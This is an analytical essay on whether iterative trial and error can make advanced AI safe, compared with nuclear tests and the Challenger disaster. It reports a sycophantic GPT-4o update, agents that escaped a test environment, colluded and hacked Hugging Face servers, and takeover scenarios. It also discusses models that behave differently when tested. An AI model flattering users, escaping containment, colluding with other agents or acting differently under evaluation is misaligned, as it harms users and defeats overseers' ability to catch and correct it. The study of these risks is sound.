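Carlsmith (2024), in *On “first critical tries” in AI alignment*, defines the critical moment more exactly as the point when AI systems could kill or disempower all humans if they tried. One system might be able to do this alone, several might have to coordinate, or many might do it without coordinating if they all sought power during the same period. People can still learn from smaller failures, for example by catching a system that tries to take over. They also sometimes succeed at difficult things on the first attempt, as with the moon landing, but Carlsmith notes that they usually do so by practising in safer conditions that resemble the real ones. The worry is that no such conditions may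 exist for AI.

Trial and error could also fail even if no system is powerful enough to take over. Wentworth (2022), in *Worlds Where Iterative Design Fails*, imagines a manager who pays programmers to reduce the number of error messages on his dashboard. They fix some errors but also stop the software from reporting others. Wentworth thinks reinforcement learning from human feedback has the same flaw, because it rewards a system for looking good to people, even when they have overlooked a problem.

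In another of his examples, an AI system designs a cheap fusion generator that anyone can build in a garage. It works perfectly, so nobody thinks to ask whether it can easily be turned into a bomb. Leaded petrol shows a different difficulty. It made engines run more smoothly, but the damage it did became clear only after decades of large-scale use.

Wentworth concludes that people who want to reduce the risk of extinction should mostly prepare for worlds where trial and error fails, since humanity will probably survive in the others. This is advice about where to spend effort, not evidence that trial and error will fail. A researcher who thinks failure has only a 20% chance could follow it without being overconfident. The advice also relies on somebody doing the testing and repair that make the other worlds safe.

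### What the two sides disagree about

Both sides expect weak systems to fail and developers to learn from the failures. Comments on Yudkowsky's post quote a reply to *AGI Ruin* by Paul Christiano, one of the inventors of debate, which says that people will learn a lot about alignment from trial and error. Another commenter answers that the question is whether they will learn enough. The two sides therefore disagree about how closely weak systems' failures resemble those of strong systems, and whether the weak systems' failures come early enough for developers to act.

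Small differences in assumptions about whether faults appear in weaker systems, and whether repairs still work in more capable ones, can greatly change the estimated chance of avoiding catastrophe. In an invented example, any of ten independent faults could make a very capable system catastrophic. If all ten appear in weaker systems, and each repair has a 99% chance of still working in the capable one, the chance that all ten repairs hold is about 90%. Suppose instead that only nine appear early, each of their repairs has a 95% chance of holding, and there is a 50% chance that developers avoided the tenth fault by luck. The chance of success is then about 32%. People who have watched the same failures and repairs could reasonably hold either set of assumptions.

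The danger also depends on how a system fails. One commenter points out that a misaligned system might cheat on its tasks or behave erratically without plotting to seize power. Developers would probably survive such failures and could learn from them. Someone who thinks misaligned systems will usually plot has much more reason to fear the first critical try.

Christiano is an example of how someone can believe that experiments teach a lot and still doubt that anyone will have time to run enough of them. *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that in November 2026 he predicted that AI systems might be able to take over within six to twelve months, and that he called for a pause until alignment and security are much better.

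Developers could collect evidence on the first point by recording whether the repairs they make for one model still work in the next. If repairs often failed, Yudkowsky's view would look stronger. A long run of successes would give only limited support to the opposing view, because none of those models could have overpowered its developers. An article in Lawfare notes that Yudkowsky and his colleague Nate Soares are not worried about any system that exists today.

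### The flattering update

On April 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model most people then used in ChatGPT. Users soon complained that the updated model praised almost any idea. VentureBeat's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT’s sycophancy and explains what went wrong* (2025) describes reports that it supported delusions and destructive plans. It also fuelled anger and urged people to act impulsively, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, so many people could have received bad responses even if such responses were rare.

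OpenAI began restoring the earlier version on April 28. By the next day it had finished for free users and expected to finish for paying users within hours, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT model update after complaints about tone* (2025).

OpenAI had tested the update before release. Its automated tests generally looked good, although none specifically measured flattery, and the small group of users who tried the model liked it. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI released it anyway because of the favourable results, and later called this the wrong decision.

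The expert testers' unease was probably better evidence than users' approval. Suppose, using invented figures, that test users like 80% of sound updates and 90% of flattering ones, while expert testers feel uneasy about 10% of sound updates and 40% of flattering ones. Someone who initially saw a 10% chance that the update was flattering should have raised it to only 11% after learning that users liked it, but to 33% after also learning of the testers' unease. People's enjoyment of a model was always likely to be a poor test for flattery.

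In this episode, OpenAI corrected the product within days and changed some of its beliefs about testing. It said it would add tests for flattery and would let concerns like the testers' block a release even when the numbers looked good. The programmer Simon Willison, who had found OpenAI's first statement thin, compared its fuller explanation to a good engineering report on an outage, though the fault this time was what he called a "personality bug" (Willison, 2025).

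The incident did much less to correct the agenda of training models on human approval. OpenAI had started to reward the model for thumbs-up ratings from users and concluded that it had given those ratings too much weight, which treats the failure as a mistake in the settings. Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, drew a more worrying conclusion. He told Fortune (2025) that the written specification central to OpenAI's approach to alignment has a section against flattery. The company had described the behaviour it wanted, trained a model to show it and got something clearly different. One incident can't settle which interpretation is right, and a confident supporter of the method could accept OpenAI's explanation without doubting the method itself.

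Wentworth's worry about human feedback was partly right, since the approval that OpenAI measured had encouraged the flattery. But users then complained in public, which gave the company feedback that its ratings had not captured. Users noticed the flattery because it was so blatant, and a slightly less flattering update might still be in use.

### Agents that left their test environments

In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that a large group of its AI agents had escaped from a test environment and broken into the servers of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, to look for information they needed for a task. Anthropic has also disclosed that its agents got out of test environments and hacked other systems, Reuters noted in a December 2026 article about a Bloomberg report.

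OpenAI brought in METR to investigate. Two of METR's staff and a contractor from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, wrote METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). They spent six days at OpenAI, according to InfoQ's *Independent Investigation of Hugging Face Incident Reveals How Agents Collaborated and Behaved* (2026). OpenAI had meant to keep roughly 700 agents apart, but the agents found a way to communicate and worked together on goals that none could have achieved alone.

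That finding matters for Carlsmith's case in which several systems coordinate. Some safety plans rely on AI systems to check one another. Debate, for example, requires two systems to compete. The incident doesn't show that debaters would collude, because its agents had reasons to cooperate that debaters would lack. But a developer can no longer assume that agents will stay separate just because it intended them to.

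The incident led OpenAI to change how it contains and supervises agents. This was a correction to its internal practice, because the failure happened in a test and not in a released product. Mowshowitz (2026), in *METR and Redwood Offer Holy #%^@ Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack*, welcomed the practical steps in OpenAI's own report, which also covered training and incident response, but was disappointed that the company reflected so little on its safety culture and its approach to alignment. Mowshowitz had expected failures like this one and is not a neutral reader. Still, he identifies the same gap as in the GPT-4o case, between repairing a fault and asking whether the method that allowed it is sound.

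The incident is weak evidence on the larger dispute, because both sides expected less capable systems to misbehave. Supporters of iterative deployment can say that people caught the agents, investigated them and improved their safeguards. But the agents also did real damage from inside a test, which undermines the assumption that developers can study dangerous behaviour safely before release. If safe testing becomes harder with stronger models, trial and error could become dangerous well before a model can overpower everyone.

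Regulators have moved more slowly than the companies. By mid-October, the European Commission had reportedly asked both companies how they contain and test their models (The Next Web, *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports*, 2026). Some lawyers argue that the EU's AI Act doesn't cover such tests because it exempts research. Reuters reports that the Commission plans to open formal investigations as soon as December, about five months after OpenAI's disclosure. At METR's estimated rate, the length of task AI models can complete will have more than doubled in that time.

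*Policy on the AI Exponential* compares political institutions to Treebeard, the talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a full day to say hello. Its author, Amodei, is the chief executive of Anthropic, one of the companies these slow institutions would have to regulate.

### Whether the evidence reaches the people who decide

Someone inside a company may find a problem long before the public does. The people who approved the GPT-4o release knew of the testers' doubts but gave them too little weight. In other cases, evidence may never reach the people who decide on a release because employees are afraid to pass it on.

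That fear is central to a dispute over OpenAI's firing of three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Fired Safety Researchers Deny Misconduct* (2026) reports that they published a letter on October 8, 2026, a week after the first news of the firings, denying that they had mishandled sensitive information. OpenAI replied the next day that an investigation had found violations of clear policies on sensitive information. The company called the violations a breach of trust and said the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

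According to *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Chan, 2026), Korbak said the company told him it had fired him for how he communicated with METR, and that talking to METR was his job. Balesni had worked with other companies on commitments to keep AI systems monitorable. The letter said he had taken care to remove sensitive details before sharing material, and he believed the company had fired all three for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests. The researchers feared that how OpenAI talked about the firings had made former colleagues less willing to disagree openly.

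OpenAI has not said exactly what the three did, so outsiders cannot tell which account is right. The company has a legitimate interest in controlling sensitive information, and it might give outside evaluators less access if staff ignored its rules. Even if its account is right, the firings could discourage others from reporting problems.

If employees were afraid to speak up, their silence would be less reassuring. Suppose that employees warn an outside evaluator 80% of the time when there is a serious problem and 10% of the time when there is none. An evaluator who initially thought a serious problem was as likely as not, and then heard nothing, should be about 82% confident that there is none. If fear reduced the figures to 30% and 5%, she should be only about 58% confident. But she might not know that the figures had changed, and so remain too confident. The company's leaders could make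 the same mistake about silence from their own staff.

An overconfident employee might speak up anyway, a benefit that the models of research communities leave out. But a company that protects people who raise doubts can get the same warnings from employees who are only 30% sure that something is wrong. The company would also know how seriously to take those warnings.

### A wait before the next model

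In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Amodei proposed laws that would make companies assess risks, submit to outside testing and give evaluators access similar to employees'. The laws would also slow the use of AI to build better AI. He suggested that companies wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help develop the next one. Amodei opposes a general pause because he thinks careful developers can make the risks very small and he doesn't want authoritarian states to build advanced AI first.

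Anthropic set itself a wait of only 14 days, though Amodei said it might grow, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026). The company also delayed the start of training for its next model by at least six weeks, until January. In the meantime, it moved staff to security work and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. Although these issues were not signs of misalignment, they show that a company can find many problems when it gives people time to look.

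David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning regulation that serves the companies it is supposed to control (Axios, *AI leaders beg*, 2026). The concern is reasonable because established companies can often afford audits and delays more easily than new competitors can, but it doesn't show that the tests would fail to find errors. Karpf's *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026) had already asked whether the industry should police itself, and pointed out that Anthropic was winning the race it wanted to slow. Karpf favours regulation, however, so his doubts about Amodei lead him to want more outside control. Terry's *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (2026) reports that the proposals have met a "chilly reception" outside Anthropic.

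How much a wait reveals depends on the fault. Faults as obvious as GPT-4o's flattery would probably appear within 14 days if enough people used the model. Rarer faults take longer. Suppose a company's staff have 100,000 conversations a day with a new model, and a fault appears once in a million conversations. The chance that it appears at least once is about 75% in 14 days and more than 99% in 60 days, but someone must still recognise it.

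Outside investigations also take weeks. METR published its report on August 26, less than two months after OpenAI's disclosure in July. A similar investigation could fit into a wait of 60 to 90 days, but probably not 14. The longer wait is useful because a flawed model that immediately helped build its successor might pass on its flaws before investigators had finished.

Researchers would usually pursue a mistaken agenda for much longer than a single 90-day wait. Google DeepMind's team took nearly 18 months, about six times as long, to change course on sparse autoencoders. Several waits could add up, though. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, supposes that six more generations of Claude will separate the start of rapid self-improvement from a critical level of capability. Six waits of 14 days would total only 84 days, but six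 of 90 days would total 540, or about 18 months. The longer waits might give researchers time to discover that an agenda was wrong, provided they chose tests it could fail.

Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, thinks making the risk very small will take many years of slowdown and probably an international agreement. He doubts that researchers are within a year or two of knowing with high confidence how to align superintelligent AI. If he is right, even six long waits would be too short.

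Some errors would stay hidden almost no matter how long people waited, such as those of a model that can tell when it is being tested, or one that would misbehave only if it could overpower people. Harm that builds up slowly, as it did with leaded petrol, might take years of public use to appear.

A company whose safety staff are sure of their model could easily spend a 90-day delay repeating tests the model has already passed. It would learn more if it gave outsiders that time to look for faults and announced in advance which results would extend the delay. Amodei says Anthropic will extend its current training delay if it is not satisfied with its safety and security progress by January, which leaves the company to judge its own work.

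## Other engineering fields: when the full test was itself dangerous

Before a company releases a powerful AI system, it has to judge from theory and smaller tests whether the release will be safe. Nuclear physicists and rocket engineers have made similar judgements about tests that could kill people. They sometimes settled the question in advance and sometimes discovered their mistake only when the test went wrong.

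### Whether a bomb could set fire to the air

In the summer of 1942, the physicist Edward Teller noticed that a nuclear explosion would create temperatures never before reached on Earth. The heat might make nitrogen nuclei in the air fuse, releasing energy that could spread the reaction through the whole atmosphere. Ord (2022) recounts in *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb* that J. Robert Oppenheimer took the idea to his superior, Arthur Compton, who thought it better to accept Nazi rule than to run such a risk. Further calculations soon convinced Teller and his colleagues that the atmosphere would not ignite.

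The Los Alamos report LA-602 sets out the argument. Very hot air gains energy when nuclei fuse and loses it when electrons radiate it away. The reaction can spread only if the gains exceed the losses. The physicists did not know how readily nitrogen nuclei react, so they deliberately exaggerated the danger by assuming that every direct collision between fast enough nuclei would cause a reaction. Even then, the losses exceeded the gains at every temperature.

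The margin was smallest at about 100 billion degrees, where it was only a factor of 1.6. But heating enough air to that temperature would have taken a bomb with a volume of more than 1,000 cubic metres. The physicists still called further work "highly desirable", because their argument was complex and had little experimental support.

Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon* dates the report to 1946, so this version came after the first nuclear test in July 1945. The physicists had settled the question among themselves before the test. *Security Mindset in the Manhattan Project* quotes one of them, Hans Bethe, agreeing that he had been completely certain and had not thought about the danger as he watched. His evidence may have justified near-certainty, so he was not necessarily overconfident.

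Ord is less comfortable with how the physicists checked. Wartime secrecy ruled out outside review, and they wanted their country to have the bomb, which may have biased them. He suggests that a second team could have studied the problem separately and a "red team" could have looked for the strongest arguments against going ahead.

### The test that exposed the error

On 1 March 1954, the United States detonated a thermonuclear device at Bikini Atoll in the Marshall Islands, in a test named Castle Bravo. The planners expected a yield of 6 megatons, according to the National Security Archive's *60th Anniversary of Castle BRAVO Nuclear Test*, but the yield was 15. About 40% of the lithium in the fuel was lithium-6. The rest was lithium-7, which the designers had assumed would add almost nothing to the yield. But fast neutrons split the lithium-7 and produced more fuel for fusion, and Ord writes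 that lithium-7 contributed more energy than lithium-6 did.

*Probing the Improbable* (Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, 2008) classifies this as a failure of the model rather than the underlying theory. The designers understood nuclear physics well but left out a reaction that mattered.

Fallout reached inhabited atolls within hours. *Castle Bravo* (Kunkle and Ristvet, 2013), an official history, reports that about 665 islanders received too much radiation and that three atolls needed emergency evacuation. The fallout also contaminated a Japanese fishing boat, and one of its crew died.

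Kunkle and Ristvet argue that the atolls would have been in the fallout even at the expected yield, so the lithium error does not explain all of this. The size of a mushroom cloud depends only weakly on the yield, and a 7-megaton test later in the series produced a cloud not much smaller than Bravo's. The forecasters' main mistake was to underestimate the fallout from the top of the cloud. Kunkle and Ristvet worked for Los Alamos and an American defence agency, so they had a stake in the question, but the comparison between the two clouds supports their argument.

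Eleven days before the test, the designers had told its organisers that 15 megatons was unlikely but possible, so the yield was not a complete surprise. William Ogle, who led the scientific group, assumed an even higher maximum yield when he decided how far away aircraft should stay, which may have saved lives. His caution did not protect the islanders, because the fallout forecast was wrong for a separate reason.

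An earlier success may have made the organisers less careful. Before a 10.4-megaton test in 1952, they moved the people of the nearest inhabited atoll onto a ship because they knew so little about the fallout from such large explosions. After the test, they measured puzzlingly little fallout. They did not evacuate Rongelap before the 1954 Bravo test, which contaminated it and other atolls.

Ord uses Castle Bravo to question the wartime calculation about the atmosphere. Similar scientists with more time and knowledge later made a serious error, so he doubts that the chance of a major error in 1942 was below 1%. The comparison is a little unfair, because the Bravo designers' 6 megatons was a best estimate, while the earlier calculation deliberately exaggerated the danger. But exaggerating the known reactions gives less protection against a process nobody has thought of. The Los Alamos physicists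 acknowledged this when they wrote that "some other less simple mode of burning" remained a distant possibility.

### The chance that the argument is wrong

When experts calculate that a disaster has a one-in-a-million chance, they have really calculated its chance if their argument is sound. Ord and colleagues give a formula that includes the other possibility:

P(disaster) = P(disaster if sound) × P(sound) + P(disaster if flawed) × P(flawed)

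Suppose the experts' argument implies a risk of one in a million if it is sound, but it has a 1% chance of being flawed, in which case the risk is 1%. The possibility that the argument is sound contributes just under one in a million to the total risk, and the possibility that it is flawed contributes 1% of 1%, or one in ten thousand. The total is about one in ten thousand, a hundred times the experts' figure. A more precise calculation would not help much, because even if it lowered the experts' figure to one in a billion, the total would still be about one in ten thousand.

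A second argument helps much more if it is independent of the first. If it also has a 1% chance of being flawed, both are flawed in only one case in 10,000, and the total risk falls to about two in a million. But if half of each argument's 1% chance comes from a shared assumption, the total risk is still about one in 20,000.

Overconfidence in an argument can therefore be dangerous even when the calculation contains no mistake. A researcher who gives her argument a 0.01% chance of being flawed, when the evidence supports 1%, will put the total risk at two in a million, which is about fifty times too low.

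Before Brookhaven National Laboratory started a new particle collider, physicists argued that it was safe because similar collisions happen constantly in nature without destroying planets or stars. Five years after the collider started running, Tegmark and Bostrom pointed out a gap in this argument. Even if such collisions destroyed most planets, anyone alive to consider the question would be on a planet that had survived. They corrected the argument and found that the risk was below one in a trillion per year, so the original conclusion was right even though the argument for it was incomplete.

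The safety analysis for a more powerful machine, the Large Hadron Collider near Geneva, relied on several arguments. One was that any tiny black holes it produced would evaporate at once. Another was that if they did not evaporate and could swallow the Earth quickly, similar black holes made by cosmic rays would already have destroyed dense stars that astronomers can still see. One of the physicists spoke of a risk below 1 in 10⁴⁰. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) objects that a figure this low is not robust, because the chance that it is wrong is much larger than the figure itself.

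The hardest number to estimate is the risk if the argument is flawed, and Ord and colleagues admit that we have very little idea what it is for the collider. In the first example, changing it from 1% to 0.001% would bring the total risk back to about one in a million. People who disagree about that number can use the formula to identify their disagreement, but not to settle it.

### Warnings that did not stop the launch

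On 28 January 1986, the space shuttle Challenger broke apart shortly after launch, killing its crew of seven. Hot gas had leaked past the rubber O-rings that sealed a joint in one of the booster rockets. Gas had also eroded some O-rings on earlier flights.

The physicist Richard Feynman served on the commission that investigated the accident. His *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle* reports that estimates of the chance of losing a shuttle ranged from about 1 in 100, from working engineers, to 1 in 100,000, from managers. The managers' figure implied that NASA could launch a shuttle every day for 300 years and expect to lose only one. Of nearly 2,900 earlier rocket flights, 121 had failed, or about 1 in 25. Feynman thought careful work might bring the failure rate for a modern rocket below 1 in 100, but probably not to 1 in 1,000.

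The manufacturer's engineers put the chance of failure for the shuttle's main engines alone at 1 in 10,000, while NASA's own engineers put it at 1 in 300. The shuttles eventually flew 135 missions and two were lost, or about 1 in 68, even though NASA redesigned the booster joints after the first loss.

Challenger's last flight was the shuttle programme's 25th, and the first 24 had returned safely. If the chance of losing a shuttle on each flight was 1 in 100, as engineers estimated, the chance of 24 safe flights in a row was 79%. If it was 1 in 100,000, as managers estimated, 24 safe flights were almost certain. The safe record therefore favoured the managers' figure by a likelihood ratio of only about 1.3. Strong evidence came only with the accident, which killed seven people and was 1,000 times more probable on the engineers' figure.

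The eroded rings were better evidence than the safe landings, but officials treated them as reassuring. The gas had eroded a third of a ring's radius, and an experiment had shown that a ring failed only when cut to its centre. Officials called this a safety factor of three. Feynman objected that the rings were not supposed to erode at all. If a crack goes a third of the way through a beam in a new bridge, the design has failed, even if the bridge is still standing. Nobody understood why the erosion varied from flight to flight, so nobody could rule out erosion three times as deep on the next.

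NASA's safety factor of three was larger than the 1.6 in the Los Alamos report but much less reassuring. The physicists had calculated theirs using assumptions that exaggerated the danger, while NASA's measured only how much unexpected damage a part had survived so far.

NASA also relaxed its standards for the main engines. American aviation rules count a cracked turbine blade as a failure. After finding cracks in many blades, NASA began to count only a complete break as a failure. Feynman remarks that "with this definition no engine has yet failed". Someone who wants an alignment agenda to succeed could do the same by deciding, after each bad result, that only a worse one would count against the agenda.

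Roger Boisjoly and his colleagues did speak up, but they lacked the authority to stop the launch. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) describes NASA's response to them as disdainful. The engineers did not need to be overconfident to be useful, since even a well-supported 1% chance of killing the crew is a good reason to repair a joint before launching.

### How far the comparison with alignment goes

Two of these three judgements failed badly. Even if someone had picked the cases at random, the 95% interval for the true failure rate would run from about 9% to 99%. But these cases are famous because the stakes were unusual or people died, and historians have not written about many sound safety calculations. The cases can show that certain kinds of error are possible, but not how common those errors are or what would have happened if the people involved had been less confident.

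| | Igniting the atmosphere | Castle Bravo | Challenger | Very capable AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Theory | Good enough to limit the danger | Good, but the models left out important effects | Nobody understood the erosion | No agreed way to calculate the risk |
| Checkers | Colleagues in a secret project | Colleagues in a secret project | Engineers who reported to the managers | Developers' own staff and some outsiders |
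| Could the tested object respond to the test? | No | No | No | Possibly |
| Recovery from failure | None | Testing continued, but nobody could undo the exposure | Shuttles flew again, but the crew had died | Depends on whether people can still shut it down |

Los Alamos physicists could usefully exaggerate the danger because they had equations for how energy would be gained and lost. Alignment researchers have no similar equations for the chance that a system will turn against people. *Big Bang, Low Bar* argues that this is only a difference of degree, since NASA had no large statistical trials of the shuttle either. But NASA had the record of nearly 2,900 rocket flights, and nobody has a comparable record of AI systems able to overpower people.

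With less theory to rely on, a safety argument for such a system is more likely to be flawed. Suppose the argument implies a 1% risk but has a 20% chance of being flawed, in which case the risk is 30%. The total risk is then about 7%. Supporters who believed the 1% figure would be badly overconfident, even though they claimed a far larger risk than the collider physicists did.

People may also disagree about which assumption is cautious. In 1939, Enrico Fermi thought the conservative course was to play down the possibility of a nuclear chain reaction, while Leo Szilard thought it was to assume that one would happen and take precautions. Ord has seen the same confusion in discussions of AI. Many AI researchers use "conservative" to mean assuming that progress will be no faster than expected, whereas safety experts use it to mean planning for faster progress.

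The history of the atomic bomb also supports independent checking. British and German scientists both mismeasured how well graphite would work in a reactor. The Americans pointed out the British mistake, but the Germans never discovered their own and came to depend on a single supply of heavy water, which the Allies repeatedly sabotaged. Unlike the wartime physicists, AI developers can let outsiders check their work without giving it to an enemy.

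Nitrogen, lithium and rubber also behave the same way whether or not anyone is testing them. Engineers can therefore test materials first, then parts, then the whole machine, and expect the results to still apply. Feynman recommends this order and criticises NASA for designing the shuttle's main engine all at once, which made faults expensive to find and fix. AI developers have less choice than NASA did, because training produces a whole model and they cannot build and test its honesty as a separate part. Evaluation awareness adds a problem that rocket engineers do not face, because a model that recognises a test may behave differently in use.

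Some people may also recover from a failure more easily than others. The bomb designers gained from Castle Bravo because they learned that lithium-7 was a good fuel and made it the main ingredient of later weapons. The islanders had no say in the test and had to live with the effects of the radiation. An AI developer might likewise learn a great deal from a disastrous release, while much of the harm falls on people who never agreed to take the risk.
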